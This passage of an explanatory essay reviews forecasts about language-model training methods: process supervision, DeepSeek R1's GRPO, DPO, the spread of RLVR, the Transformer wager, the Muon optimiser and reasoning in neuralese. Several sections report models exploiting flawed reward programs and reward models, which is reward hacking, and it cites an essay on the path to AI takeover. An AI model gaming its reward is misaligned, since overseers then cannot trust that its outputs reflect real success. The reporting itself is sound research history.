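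In January 2024 Irpan had expected something close to this, with developers eventually using direct human feedback only to start off reward models for new uses and to spot-check model-generated data. He was unsure how long this would take. R1's helpfulness training fitted the description a year later, but there is too little public information to say whether most developers work this way.

In 2022, Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gave a more specific picture in her essay *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*. It assumes that a company pretrains a model and then trains it on many kinds of difficult task, using people's evaluations as a large part of the reward. Cotra called this human feedback on diverse tasks. She used it as the starting assumption for an argument about danger and gave no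 date for it. Developers did go on to apply reinforcement learning to a growing range of tasks after pretraining. But for mathematics and code the reward came mostly from programs, so human feedback was a smaller part of the process than the name suggests. Her argument does not depend much on whether people or programs give the reward, because a model can learn to exploit a flawed program as well as a flawed human judge.

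### Rewarding each step or only the result

In 2022 and 2023, a more immediate question for researchers was what to reward. A model can reach the right answer to a math problem through two mistakes that cancel out, and training that rewards only the answer reinforces both. The alternative, called process supervision, is to judge every step.

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind made the first careful comparison of rewarding results and rewarding steps, in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. They found that rewarding results was enough to get correct final answers on school mathematics and needed fewer labels, but that getting the reasoning right as well required step-level feedback or something that approximated it. As a rule of thumb, they suggested rewarding results where a reliable and complete test exists and rewarding steps elsewhere.

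The following year, OpenAI researchers made a stronger case for feedback on each step in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023). They had a version of GPT-4 write solutions to competition problems and hired people to mark each step as good, bad or neutral. The labelers usually stopped at the first bad step, and they produced about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these labels, then scored each solution by multiplying the probabilities that its steps were correct. Ten steps at 95% each give a score of 0.60, but if one of them drops to 10%, the score falls to 0.06.

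To test the reward model, they generated many solutions to each problem and let it choose one. Its choices were correct for 78.2% of 500 test problems. On 234 questions from recent exams that GPT-4 could not have seen in pretraining, the results were:

| How the solution was chosen | Correct |
|---|---|
| Reward model trained on steps | 72.9% |
| Reward model trained on results | 63.8% |
| Most common answer | 61.3% |

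The two reward models had learned from different sets of solutions, which made the comparison unfair. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment in which both kinds of model learned from the same solutions, and the large step-level model marked those solutions in place of people. Step-level training gave better results at every amount of data.

This was good evidence that step-level labels produce a better judge. But Lightman and colleagues deliberately did not use the judge to train the model that wrote the solutions, so their experiment did not test whether the judge would remain reliable when a model was trained to maximize its scores.

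"Let's Verify Step by Step" found that process supervision, which trains a model to follow reasoning that humans approve, also performed better than the alternative. Safer methods often reduce performance, which can put developers off, so the paper suggested that this result "could lead to increased adoption of process supervision". It did not claim that adoption would increase, and it warned that the result might not extend beyond mathematics.

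### What DeepSeek tried and dropped

DeepSeek took the other side in January 2025. For its experimental model R1-Zero, it skipped supervised fine-tuning and applied reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model. A program gave a reward for a correct final answer and another for putting the reasoning and the answer in the right format. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and the training software compared each reward with the others in the group:

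advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Leaving aside the format reward, suppose four of the 16 answers are correct and earn 1, and the rest earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. This algorithm, GRPO, does not need the second network that PPO uses to estimate how well the model is likely to do. On AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

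DeepSeek had also tried a reward model that scored individual steps. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) recounts why DeepSeek abandoned it. In general reasoning, it is hard to define a step and to judge whether one is correct. A learned reward model also "inevitably leads to reward hacking", in DeepSeek's words, and retraining it complicates the whole process.

In a second failed attempt, DeepSeek used Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many possible continuations and concentrates on the promising ones. The method had been central to AlphaGo, the DeepMind system that beat the best human players at Go. But a text can continue in far more ways than a game of Go, and DeepSeek could not train a model accurate enough to guide the search.

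R1 is consistent with the 2023 result. DeepSeek agreed that step-level reward models were good at picking the best of several finished answers, which is what Lightman and colleagues had tested, but said they added too little during reinforcement learning to justify the extra computation. For reasoning tasks, DeepSeek also avoided learned reward models that judge only the result, so the method that beat process supervision was a program that checks answers. *Let's Verify Step by Step* had used such a program for grading but had not tried it as the reward for training a model. DeepSeek's failure is also limited evidence against process supervision, since a different team might have made it work.

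DeepSeek did use learned reward models to train the finished R1. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes in a later revision how DeepSeek alternated between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The first round of reinforcement learning covered only reasoning and used rule-based rewards. The second round covered all tasks, and DeepSeek used preference rewards only in the last 400 of that round's 1,700 steps, because using them for longer risked reward hacking.

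### Step-level rewards since R1

At the end of 2025, Raschka judged that step-level reward models had not been very successful so far, but he expected developers to score explanations more often. He cited DeepSeekMath-V2, a November 2025 model that DeepSeek had trained with a second language model judging its proofs. DeepSeek had rejected such learned judges for reasoning tasks with R1, ten months earlier.

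Papers from 2026 treat the underlying problem as unsolved. *VeriGate* (2026) reports that step-level reward models help identify which part of an answer deserves credit during training, but that models trained directly against them learn to exploit their flaws. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) proposes checking steps with a program instead of a learned judge that could be fooled. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training a model to predict whether a solution is correct, rewarding only the final verdict. It finds that the model also gets better at checking individual steps, which would make the expensive human labels unnecessary.

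Process supervision therefore remains at level 1 or 2 as a training reward, more than three years after Lightman and colleagues hoped for wider adoption. The first half of the 2022 rule of thumb has held up better than any other forecast in this dispute, because developers rewarded results where reliable tests existed. The second half has not held up, because for writing or advice, where no such test exists, R1's reward model scored the finished response and not the steps towards it.

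### The expected victory of direct preference optimisation

Another proposed change would have removed reinforcement learning altogether. Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford University introduced DPO in 2023. They started from the quantity that RLHF maximises, average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model π₀. For any reward *r*, mathematicians can write down the best possible model π. It gives each answer *y* a probability proportional to π₀(*y*) × exp(*r*(*y*)/β). Solving for the reward gives:

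*r*(*y*) = β × log[π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)] + a constant

The constant is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it cancels when a person compares two of them. Putting this reward into the formula for human choices leaves an error that depends only on the language model:

error = −log σ( β × log[π(*y*₁)/π₀(*y*₁)] − β × log[π(*y*₂)/π₀(*y*₂)] )

Here *y*₁ is the answer the person preferred, *y*₂ is the one they rejected, and σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + exp(−*x*)). At the start of training π equals π₀ and the error is 0.69. With β = 0.1, making the preferred answer ten times as likely and the rejected one a tenth as likely reduces the error to 0.49. Developers can run this like ordinary supervised training, because the language model does not have to write new answers as it learns.

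Many researchers found DPO attractive, but a dated forecast that it would replace reinforcement learning by a particular year is hard to find. Irpan came close to making one in January 2024, when he wrote that "at least in my research bubble" the field was drifting from general reinforcement learning towards DPO and similar methods. He also thought that better reinforcement learning algorithms were hard to justify when the same computation could go into pretraining or supervised fine-tuning.

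He was right about the drift. Meta chose DPO over reinforcement learning for Llama 3 in 2024, which took the method to level 3. Raschka names DPO as one of the few university ideas to become mainstream in recent years. But anyone who concluded that reinforcement learning was falling out of use was proved wrong within a year. The two ended up being used together. Olmo 3's developers, for example, used supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then RLVR.

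DPO and PPO are rival ways of learning from human preferences, so we can learn little about rewards from other sources by comparing them. Once developers could get a reward from a program, they had a reason unrelated to preference data for using reinforcement learning. DPO in its original form also learns from a fixed set of answers, while RLVR lets a model try a problem many times and learn from the attempts that work.

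### How fast RLVR spread

In August 2024 Karpathy wrote that nobody had convincingly demonstrated "production-grade actual RL" on a language model in an open domain at scale. The software developer Simon Willison quotes the passage on his website. Karpathy did not count RLHF as actual RL, because a model soon learns to game the reward model and training has to stop. He asked how anyone could give an objective reward for summarising an article or telling a joke.

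OpenAI released a preview of o1 the next month. Karpathy's remark was still defensible, because he had written "in an open domain" and o1's gains were largest in mathematics, science and programming, where answers are easier to check. His question about jokes was also still a good one. But the remark was a poor guide to what developers would do next, because checkable tasks turned out to be valuable enough to pursue on their own.

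By December 2025, Karpathy was calling RLVR the "de facto new major stage" of training (also quoted in Willison, 2025). Raschka wrote that essentially every major developer had released a reasoning version of its model since R1.

| Level | RLHF | RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Published result | June 2017, for games and robots | January 2025, R1 |
| 2. One released model | 2022, InstructGPT | September 2024, preview of o1 |
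| 3. One leading developer's main model | November 2022, ChatGPT | January 2025 at the latest, R1 |
| 4. Most leading developers | By the start of 2025, according to Karpathy | By the end of 2025, according to Karpathy and Raschka |
| 5. A large share of training compute | No public evidence | No public evidence |

RLVR reached level 2 before level 1 because OpenAI released o1 without publishing its method in enough detail for others to repeat it. The evidence for level 4 has the same weakness as the evidence for RLHF, since neither observer checked each developer separately. A reasoning version also doesn't prove that its developer used verifiable rewards, because developers can instead train a model to imitate another model's reasoning. DeepSeek did this for several small models it released with R1.

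Even so, RLVR spread far faster than RLHF or FP8. It became standard about eleven months after DeepSeek-R1 was released. Measured from 2022, when Uesato and colleagues were already comparing rewards for final answers with rewards for reasoning steps, it took about three years, which is still quick.

Low cost helps to explain why developers adopted RLVR. Raschka cites DeepSeek's estimate that training R1 cost $294,000 on top of the base model, compared with about $5 million for the base model's final run. A developer could add RLVR to a model it already had, without risking a new pretraining run. It could also reuse much of its RLHF software and did not have to pay people for preference labels. The gain was also easy to see, unlike the few per cent that a new optimiser might save.

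Irpan's 2018 essay explains much of the rest. He looked for what the successes of reinforcement learning had in common and found that it worked best with almost unlimited practice, a simplified problem and a clear reward that was hard to game. Mathematics and programming problems offer all three to a model that has already learned the basics in pretraining. His pessimism about reinforcement learning in 2018 is therefore compatible with its success in 2025. A reader who judged new proposals by these conditions would have had good reason to take RLVR seriously, even though Irpan did not predict it in January 2024.

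By the end of 2025, Raschka was predicting that RLVR would extend beyond mathematics and code in 2026, and that continual learning, in which a model learns new material without forgetting the old, would become a focus in 2027. DeepSeek-V4's use of written criteria fits the first prediction, though he didn't say how many developers had to follow for it to count as correct. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) is more sceptical. It describes an industry of companies that build practice environments to teach models skills such as using a web browser or Excel, and argues that this advance training is pointless if models will soon learn on the job as people do.

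### "What 2026 Looks Like"

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like", a story describing each year from 2022 to 2026. Kokotajlo, later the lead author of AI 2027, reviewed the story in an interview with Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. Much of the story is about politics, chip factories and propaganda, and it makes fewer claims about training. In the interview, Kokotajlo is judging his own forecasts and interpreting what he meant in hindsight.

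Kokotajlo got the general sequence right. He predicted that developers would turn models that predict text into models that generate it usefully, then train them to write intermediate text before answering, and then combine them into systems that could act. He called the intermediate text "notes to self", which corresponds to what is now called chain of thought. In his story, developers in 2025 are less interested in making models bigger than in running them for longer before they answer. That describes 2025 well, because reasoning models spread that year, although he says he was lucky to get the years so nearly right.

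He was wrong about how developers would train models to act. In the story, they combine research on language models with research on the game-playing systems of the 2010s by training language models on games. He chose Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal. "But that was totally wrong," he told Collier. Developers instead built practice environments from mathematics, programming and web research. Meta produced a strong Diplomacy player, Cicero, in 2022, but the AI agents of 2025 were not developed from that work.

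He also predicted that in 2025 researchers would be working out how to make groups of models do "online learning better", meaning that they would keep learning while in use. This is too vague to judge firmly, since some researchers are always working on it. If it is read as a prediction that online learning would be adopted, it had failed by the end of 2025. Raschka saw no substantial breakthrough in continual learning by then, and in the interview Kokotajlo listed the move to online learning among the further changes that AI 2027 predicts.

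Under strict scoring, the story therefore has two correct forecasts about training methods, intermediate text and longer running times, and two incorrect ones, games and online learning. Neither correct forecast covers where the reward comes from. A company that had trusted the story in 2021 and built a library of games for training language models would have chosen the right stage of training to prepare for, but the games would have been the wrong material for it.

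Kokotajlo also expected AI assistants to play video games with their users, since developers could "just add the game to the training data". He now thinks he overlooked the cost. A model has to process many image tokens to follow a game in real time, and letting users play Minecraft with ChatGPT would bring OpenAI little extra revenue.

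## Forecasts that pretraining, the Transformer and the Adam optimiser would be replaced

RLVR spread within a year partly because developers could add it to models they already had. Replacing a method is harder, because the old one keeps improving while the new one matures. If a new optimiser is 20% faster than the usual one when it is published, and engineers then speed up the usual one by 10% a year, the lead is gone after two years, since 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21. Anyone forecasting a replacement has to predict how fast both methods will improve.

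Researchers have forecast the end of pretraining, language models and the Transformer, and have announced many successors to the Adam optimiser. Developers were still using all four in December 2026.

### Sutskever on the end of pretraining

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, was perhaps the most influential advocate of making models bigger and training them on more data. In November 2024 he told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. *Is Deep Learning Actually Hitting a Wall?* treated this as a major concession because of his influence as an advocate of scaling. A month later, at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, he forecast that "pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end" (Dastin, 2024).

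His reason was a shortage of text. He argued that computing power keeps growing while "we have but one internet", as The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder says AI is reaching "peak data"* reports. He compared training data to fossil fuel.

This worried people because larger training runs need more text. Under a widely used rule from DeepMind's Chinchilla research, parameters and training tokens should grow in proportion. Computation is proportional to their product, so a hundred times as much computation requires ten times as much text. DeepSeek-V3 had used 14.8 trillion tokens. Ten times that is 148 trillion, far more than the 20 to 30 trillion that Yann LeCun estimated for almost all the public text on the internet.

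The argument is sound for that recipe, but developers can change the recipe by repeating text, adding images or having models write new material. Moonshot had a model reword text for Kimi K2 in 2025. In one of its tests, ten passes over the original text gave about 24% accuracy on short factual questions, while a single pass over ten reworded versions gave about 29%.

Sutskever set no date, so his forecast can't fail, and "as we know it" leaves open what has to end. There are at least three ways to read it:

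- Developers will stop pretraining. This hadn't happened by late 2026. DeepSeek-V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra, both from that year, began with pretraining.
- Developers will change what goes into pretraining. This is already true, but it was a safe prediction, since they change the data mixture with almost every model.
- Larger pretraining runs will stop producing better models. Sutskever himself rejected this a year later.

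That rejection followed an interview in November 2025. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, he divided recent history into a period of research from 2012 to 2020, a period of scaling from 2020 to 2025, and then a new period of research. Many people took this to mean that scaling was over. Two days after its first report on the interview, The Decoder (2025) added his clarification that current methods would keep bringing improvements without stalling, but that "something important" would still be missing.

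The remaining claim is about what today's methods can ultimately achieve, and developers could accept it and still pretrain every model they build. By then Sutskever was also running Safe Superintelligence, which had far less computing power than OpenAI or Google and so stood to gain if investors believed that ideas matter more than scale.

### LeCun's five years

At Davos in January 2025, LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, gave large language models a shelf life of "probably three to five years", according to the transcript of the World Economic Forum's *Debating Technology*. He added that "within five years, nobody in their right mind would use them anymore". His next words are garbled in the transcript, but AIwire's *Meta's Chief AI Scientist Yann LeCun Questions the Longevity of Current GenAI* (2025) reports them as "at least not as the central component of an AI system".

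Near the start of the session he said only that a new paradigm would emerge within three to five years, but later he said that language models were "not going to be with us five years from now". One successful laboratory could make the first claim true, while one company still using a language model in January 2030 would make the second false. His sentence about nobody in their right mind is between the two in strength, and it has the same weakness as Vapnik's 1995 bet that nobody would be using big neural networks by 2005.

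LeCun's forecast covers both architecture and training. He expected systems that learn how the world works from video and other sensory data, predict the results of their actions and plan towards an objective. Safety limits would be built into the planning, so that nobody could talk the system out of them. He gave several reasons:

- Language models lack four things that intelligent behaviour needs: an understanding of the physical world, persistent memory, reasoning and complex planning.
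- Text is made of separate units, so a model can give a probability to every word in the dictionary. No such list exists for the next frame of a video, and predicting video in the same way had proved intractable.
- Text contains too little information. At three bytes each, 30 trillion tokens come to about 10¹⁴ bytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and takes in about two million bytes a second through the eyes, which also comes to about 10¹⁴.

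The claim about reasoning was already doubtful, as DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 that same week. Language models have since improved a great deal at reasoning and planning. LeCun dismissed additions for reasoning and planning as warts on the model, but developers have no reason to care about that if the additions work.

The comparison with a child is better evidence, but it supports a different conclusion, LeCun's view that training on text alone won't produce human-level intelligence. Developers could accept that view and still keep a language model at the centre of their products, adding images, video and tools around it. The comparison also counts raw bytes, and neighbouring moments of vision are nearly identical, so the useful information is much less than 10¹⁴ bytes.

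The earliest date he gave is January 2028 and the latest January 2030, so the forecast is still open. By late 2026 there was little evidence for it, as the leading general models were all still language models. A year after making the forecast, he had left Meta to found Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs. Back in Davos, he told an audience that the industry was "completely LLM-pilled", as Fortune (2026) reports. He was criticising the industry, but also admitting that developers hadn't begun to switch.

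For the claim about central components to come true, every serious developer would have to change in the three years that remain. FP8 was a much smaller change, and after more than four years there wasn't enough evidence to show that most leading developers had adopted it. LeCun's weaker claim is more likely to come true, partly because he didn't define "emergence". He also made the timetable conditional on his own research plan succeeding, so if the plan fails, he can blame that for a missed date.

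A scorable version of the forecast would need to define "language model", because many current models also take in images and sound, and some robots use a language model to plan and another network to control movement. One workable test is whether a system produces its main output by predicting tokens one after another.

### The wager on the Transformer

In 2022 Sasha Rush, a professor at Cornell Tech, bet Jonathan Frankle, then chief scientist of the start-up MosaicML, that on 1 January 2027 a "Transformer-like" model would no longer have the best results on most benchmark tasks in natural language processing. Rush could win without any change in training, since developers can pretrain the rival architectures on next-token prediction with AdamW.

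Rush explained his side in an October 2022 interview on Stanford's CS224U podcast. While preparing a talk on what had changed about Transformers in five years, he had concluded that nothing important had. Code from 2017 was still close to what people were using. He was also interested in S4, a "state space model" built on different principles, and he wanted to believe that someone in a small laboratory could still come up with something radically new.

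He already expected to lose the bet. He said developers of very large models have to plan years ahead, so they won't risk a major change even if a better architecture exists. Chip makers then design hardware for the Transformer, which makes alternatives even harder to try. He said the bet was as much about the sociology of science as about language processing. In 2026, Scott Alexander made much the same argument about new paradigms.

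Frankle's reasons were mostly historical. In the Gradient Dissent episode *Jonathan Frankle*, he said that researchers had tried many times to replace attention and had not succeeded. He said attention also used little compute compared with the other layers of a very large model, so removing it would gain little. Convolutional and recurrent networks had both lasted for decades, he added, and his customers still hardly ever asked for a Transformer to process images.

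Frankle's last point is about which architecture people use, but the wager is about which one leads the benchmarks, and an architecture can stay in use for years after losing that lead. Vision Transformers had taken first place on the ImageNet test by 2021, so convolutional networks had lost by the wager's measure even while most of Frankle's customers preferred them.

On the Latent Space podcast in May 2023, Frankle said his company had often reimplemented promising papers and been disappointed. For a model that handled unusually long texts, it had used ordinary attention, which was known to work, instead of approximations that need less compute. He was still confident in November 2024. According to TubeGraph's machine-made summary of an interview from that month, he called the idea of a sudden replacement "ahistorical", because it took about a generation to get from the previous leading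 architecture to the Transformer. He also conceded that the older architecture might have done as well if people had put the same effort into scaling it up.

### What counts as Transformer-like

The two architectures handle earlier tokens differently. In attention, each token *t* has a query *q*, and every token up to that point has a key *k* and a value *v*, all of which are lists of numbers. The output is a weighted average of the values:

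output*ₜ* = Σ weight(*qₜ*, *kᵢ*) × *vᵢ*

The weight is large when the query and key match. The model has to compare each token with all the earlier ones, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length. A text of 1,000 tokens needs about half a million comparisons, and one of 100,000 tokens needs about 5 billion.

A state space model keeps a running summary *h* of fixed size instead:

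*hₜ* = *A* × *hₜ₋₁* + *B* × *xₜ*
output*ₜ* = *C* × *hₜ*

Here *xₜ* is the new token's data, and *A*, *B* and *C* control what the model retains, adds and reads out. Each token takes the same amount of computation however long the text is, but the model can lose details because the summary has a fixed size.

Simplifying attention blurs the distinction. "Linear attention" uses the plain product of query and key as the weight. Rearranging the calculation then lets the model add each new key and value to a running table and multiply the query by that table, instead of looking back at each token. This is effectively a state space model. Goomba Lab's *On the Tradeoffs of SSMs and Transformers* notes that one prominent design, Mamba-2, fits both descriptions.

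In 2023, Frankle's colleague Abhinav Venigalla told him on the podcast that much of the bet depended on what counts as attention. Frankle joked that even a fully connected network was a Transformer with very simple attention. Rush was unsure about diffusion models, which refine a whole output over several passes, and said he would have to talk to Frankle.

Hybrids are the hardest case in practice, because developers have released several. Jamba, a 2024 model from AI21 Labs, has one attention layer for every seven Mamba layers, and Nemotron 3 Ultra also combines the two. A trader asked about Jamba on *Is attention all you need?*, Manifold's market on the wager, but got no answer there. Another trader asked Rush about mixture-of-experts models, in which only some sections of the network process each token, and Rush replied that these count as Transformers if the experts are Transformers.

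Other markets offer examples of written rules. In Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?*, a model counts as a transformer only if attention, which can be linear attention, does most of the mixing of information between tokens. Jamba would fail this test if the share were measured by number of layers. A hybrid made mostly of Mamba-2 layers might pass, depending on whether the judge regarded Mamba-2 as a form of linear attention. Manifold's *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?* resolves in the Transformer's favour if the result is too close to call.

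Looped (recurrent-depth) models are easier to classify. They pass data through the same block of layers several times, but the block usually consists of ordinary attention and feed-forward layers. Manifold's *Will the most capable, public multimodal model at the end of 2027* explicitly allows changes to how layers are connected. A looped Transformer should therefore count in Frankle's favour, and the dispute over whether OpenAI's Astra still reasons in text has little bearing on the wager.

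Frankle is very likely to win the bet on any ordinary reading of its terms. The best models with published designs still use some form of attention, although OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reveal too little about their models for outsiders to be certain that those do too. Rush's best chance is a strict ruling that hybrid models don't count as Transformers, together with evidence that hybrids lead most benchmarks.

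### Two prices for one bet

Two users, will_aldred and elifland, posted the question on the forecasting site Metaculus in May 2024. The Metaculus forecast had reached 98% by November 2025, but the Manifold price was far lower in the same period. The last two columns below give the Brier score each forecast would receive.

| Forecast | Date | People | Probability that the Transformer stays ahead | Score if Frankle wins | Score if Rush wins |
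|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | October 2024 | 13 | 72% | 0.08 | 0.52 |
| Metaculus | 2025 | 16 | 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| Manifold | August 2025 | 126 | 56% | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| Metaculus | November 2025 | 19 | 98% | 0.0004 | 0.96 |
| Manifold | April 2026 | 129 | 64% | 0.13 | 0.41 |

The wording can't explain the difference. Metaculus's title refers to "transformer models", while Manifold uses the wager's broader phrase, "Transformer-like", so Manifold's probability should be higher.

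Anyone who believed Metaculus could also have expected to profit on Manifold, where the price was 64% and a winning bet on the Transformer would have made a 56% profit in about nine months. Few people made that bet, perhaps because the currency is mostly play money and a winner would have had to wait for the deadline. Doubt about how the judge would rule on hybrids, which could decide the result, may also have deterred them. One trader who had bet against the Transformer did sell, reasoning that researchers were giving up the search for new architectures in favour of better reinforcement learning.

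The 19 Metaculus forecasters may all have been confident for the same reason. The rise from 72% to 98% is little evidence of foresight, because such a rise is expected as a deadline approaches and nothing happens. In a third forecast, Manifold's *Will transformer architectures lose their dominant position in deep learning before 2028?*, traders put the chance at 15%, which is closer to the Metaculus forecast, but only six people had traded.

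In 2025, Metaculus was a more sensible source than Manifold for estimating whether the Transformer would be replaced. The Manifold price is better read as a warning about the terms of the bet.

### How Adam and Muon change a parameter

Adam, which Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba published in 2014, and AdamW, its 2017 refinement, keep two running averages for every parameter. With typical settings for language models, each new gradient *g* changes them like this:

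*m* = 0.9 × old *m* + 0.1 × *g*
*v* = 0.95 × old *v* + 0.05 × *g*²

Both averages start at zero and are too small at first, so the software scales them up early in training. It then moves the parameter by the learning rate times *m*/√*v*. This ratio is 1 whether a parameter's gradient is always 10 or always 0.001, so both parameters move at the same speed. Adam takes smaller steps when the gradient keeps changing sign. If it flips between +1 and −1, the values nearly cancel in *m*, and the parameter moves at only about 5% of the speed it would with a constant gradient.

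Most of a Transformer's parameters sit in large tables, or matrices, that turn one list of numbers into another. Adam ignores this structure. Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues published in December 2024, uses it:

1. The software keeps one running total *M* of recent gradients for the whole table.
2. Any table can be split into separate directions, each with a strength, called its singular value. In *M*, a few directions are usually much stronger than the rest.
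3. Muon sets all the strengths to roughly 1 and keeps the directions.
4. It changes the table by the learning rate times the result.

Computing the directions exactly would be slow, so for step 3 Muon uses a shortcut called Newton–Schulz iteration. It scales *M* so that no strength exceeds 1, then applies this formula five times, using only matrix multiplications:

*X* = 3.4445 *X* − 4.7750 (*XX*ᵀ)*X* + 2.0315 (*XX*ᵀ)²*X*

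This applies the same formula to each strength *s*, with *s*³ and *s*⁵ in the last two terms. A strength of 0.1 becomes 0.34 after one round, 0.99 after two and 0.71 after five. A strength of 0.9 becomes 0.68 after five rounds, so a direction that was nine times as strong as another now has about the same influence.

Jordan and colleagues conjectured that the weak directions matter for learning and that Adam neglects them. Muon's practical advantages are easier to confirm. It stores one running quantity per parameter where Adam stores two, and its extra arithmetic usually adds less than 1% to the computation. But Muon works only on parameters arranged in tables, so developers still use AdamW for the rest of the model, typically including the layers that turn tokens into numbers and back.

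### Ten years of successors to Adam

Researchers have proposed well over a hundred optimisers for neural networks. In 2021 Robin Schmidt and colleagues compared 15 popular ones in more than 50,000 training runs and found that none of the newer ones consistently beat Adam. In 2023 a Stanford team claimed that its new optimiser, Sophia, trained language models twice as fast as Adam, and in February 2025 Moonshot claimed roughly the same for Muon.

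These were claims that a method would perform better in a comparison. Forecasts that most developers would drop Adam by a specific date are hard to find. Readers inferred that developers would switch, since an optimiser that halves the cost of training ought to spread quickly.

*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, the 2025 study by Wen and colleagues, is the best test of these claims, and it found that many of them relied on weak baselines. It covers four model sizes, from 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters, trained on one to eight times the amount of text the Chinchilla rule recommends. The researchers tuned each optimiser separately, because settings that suit one can make another perform worse.

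They also compared only finished runs. Developers normally lower the learning rate as training proceeds, which makes the error fall quickly. An optimiser that is behind halfway through can therefore finish ahead, so a graph that stops early can show the wrong one ahead.

The fastest optimisers in the study all worked on whole tables. They included Muon as well as Soap and Kron, which overtook Muon when text was plentiful. The idea behind Muon therefore does seem to help.

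A roughly tenfold increase in model size had removed most of Muon's lead over AdamW. By September 2025, Moonshot had already used Muon for a large model. A careful reader at the time could still have concluded that Muon had no future in large models, because extending the trend to hundreds of billions of parameters would leave no lead.

### How far Muon has spread

Muon could train a 1.5-billion-parameter model to the level of OpenAI's GPT-2 in 10 hours on one eight-processor machine, compared with 13.3 hours for AdamW. But Jordan and colleagues said they didn't know whether Muon would work above 20 billion parameters, whether developers could spread its calculations over thousands of processors, or whether it would help after pretraining.

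Moonshot answered the first two questions in 2025. In February it released Moonlight, a model with 16 billion parameters trained on 5.7 trillion tokens, and in July Kimi K2, with a trillion parameters trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. The larger scale exposed a new fault. In a trial run with plain Muon, some attention scores climbed past 1,000, which can wreck training. Moonshot added a rule that shrinks the query and key parameters whenever a score exceeds 100, and K2's error curve then showed no sudden jumps.

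The answer to the third question is less favourable, because Moonshot found that Muon gave little benefit for fine-tuning a model pretrained with AdamW. Developers therefore gain most by adopting Muon for a new pretraining run, when trying something new is most expensive.

Z.ai, another Chinese developer, used Muon for GLM-4.5 in the summer of 2025, and DeepSeek followed with V4 in 2026.

| Level | Earliest firm evidence for Muon | Lag from December 2024 |
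|---|---|---|
| 1. Published result | Jordan and colleagues, December 2024 | 0 |
| 2. One released model | Moonlight, February 2025 | 2 months |
| 3. One leading developer's main model | Kimi K2, July 2025 | 7 months |
| 4. Most leading developers | No public proof by December 2026 | Unknown after 24 months |
| 5. A large share of training compute | No public proof by December 2026 | Unknown after 24 months |

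Muon has therefore reached level 3. Of the six developers used to judge FP8 (Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Moonshot and OpenAI), two are documented users of Muon, and level 4 requires four. Meta used AdamW for Llama 3, the last model for which it published a detailed recipe. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI don't disclose their optimisers. Jordan later joined OpenAI, so the company has probably at least tested Muon, but that isn't evidence that its main models use it. On a list of six Chinese developers that included Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai, Muon would be one user short of a majority.

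Muon reached level 3 in seven months, which is very fast compared with 27 months for FP8 and more than five years for RLHF. The lag is short partly because the count starts with Muon and not with Shampoo, a closely related optimiser that Google researchers published in 2018. Counting from Shampoo makes the lag about seven years. Changing the optimiser is also less risky than changing the architecture, because a developer can test a new optimiser on small models and keep the rest of the model's design.

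The case is evidence against judging adoption by the size of a speed-up alone. At the largest scale they tested, Wen and colleagues found an advantage that many developers would think too small to justify a switch. Moonshot relied on its own comparisons, which showed a much larger gain, and it valued the memory savings. Nobody has reconciled the two results, and nobody outside these companies has repeated the comparison at the size of K2.

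Even at level 4, Muon would only partly have replaced Adam, because developers who train a model with Muon normally still use AdamW for the parameters that Muon can't handle. A forecast that developers will train most of their parameters with an optimiser other than Adam would then be correct, but a forecast that they will "abandon Adam" would not.

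## The forecast that models would stop reasoning in text

Muon changed how developers train a model but not how the finished model reasons. Some researchers forecast that models would switch from reasoning in text to reasoning in neuralese. The AI 2027 scenario dates this change to March 2027. In September 2026 the news site The Information reported that OpenAI had built its new model, Astra, with a technique that lets the model do more of its reasoning between written words. Whether this fulfilled any of the forecasts depends on how each one defined neuralese.

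### What a single token can carry

A language model produces each token in one forward pass, in which data travel once through the layers from first to last. The last layer then holds a list of thousands of numbers, which the model uses to choose one token. The next pass starts from that token.

A token chosen from 100,000 conveys at most log₂(100,000) ≈ 16.6 bits. A list of 4,096 16-bit numbers takes up 65,536 bits, nearly 4,000 times as much. Much of that is probably redundant, though, and the model doesn't discard all of it, because attention lets layer 50 of the next pass use what layer 49 computed for every earlier token.

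Information can therefore move forwards through the text and upwards through the layers, but it can return to a lower layer only through a token the model writes. For example, if layer 90 produces an intermediate result and the next step needs layer 10, a token has to carry that result. A problem that needs more sequential steps than one pass allows must be worked out partly in text. This is why a chain of thought makes models better at hard problems and why people can learn something by reading it.

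### Two ways round the text

In December 2024 Shibo Hao and colleagues at Meta published Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought". The model reads a question, then feeds its last layer's output, a list of numbers, back into the first layer in place of the next token. It repeats this for several steps without writing anything, before writing the answer in text.

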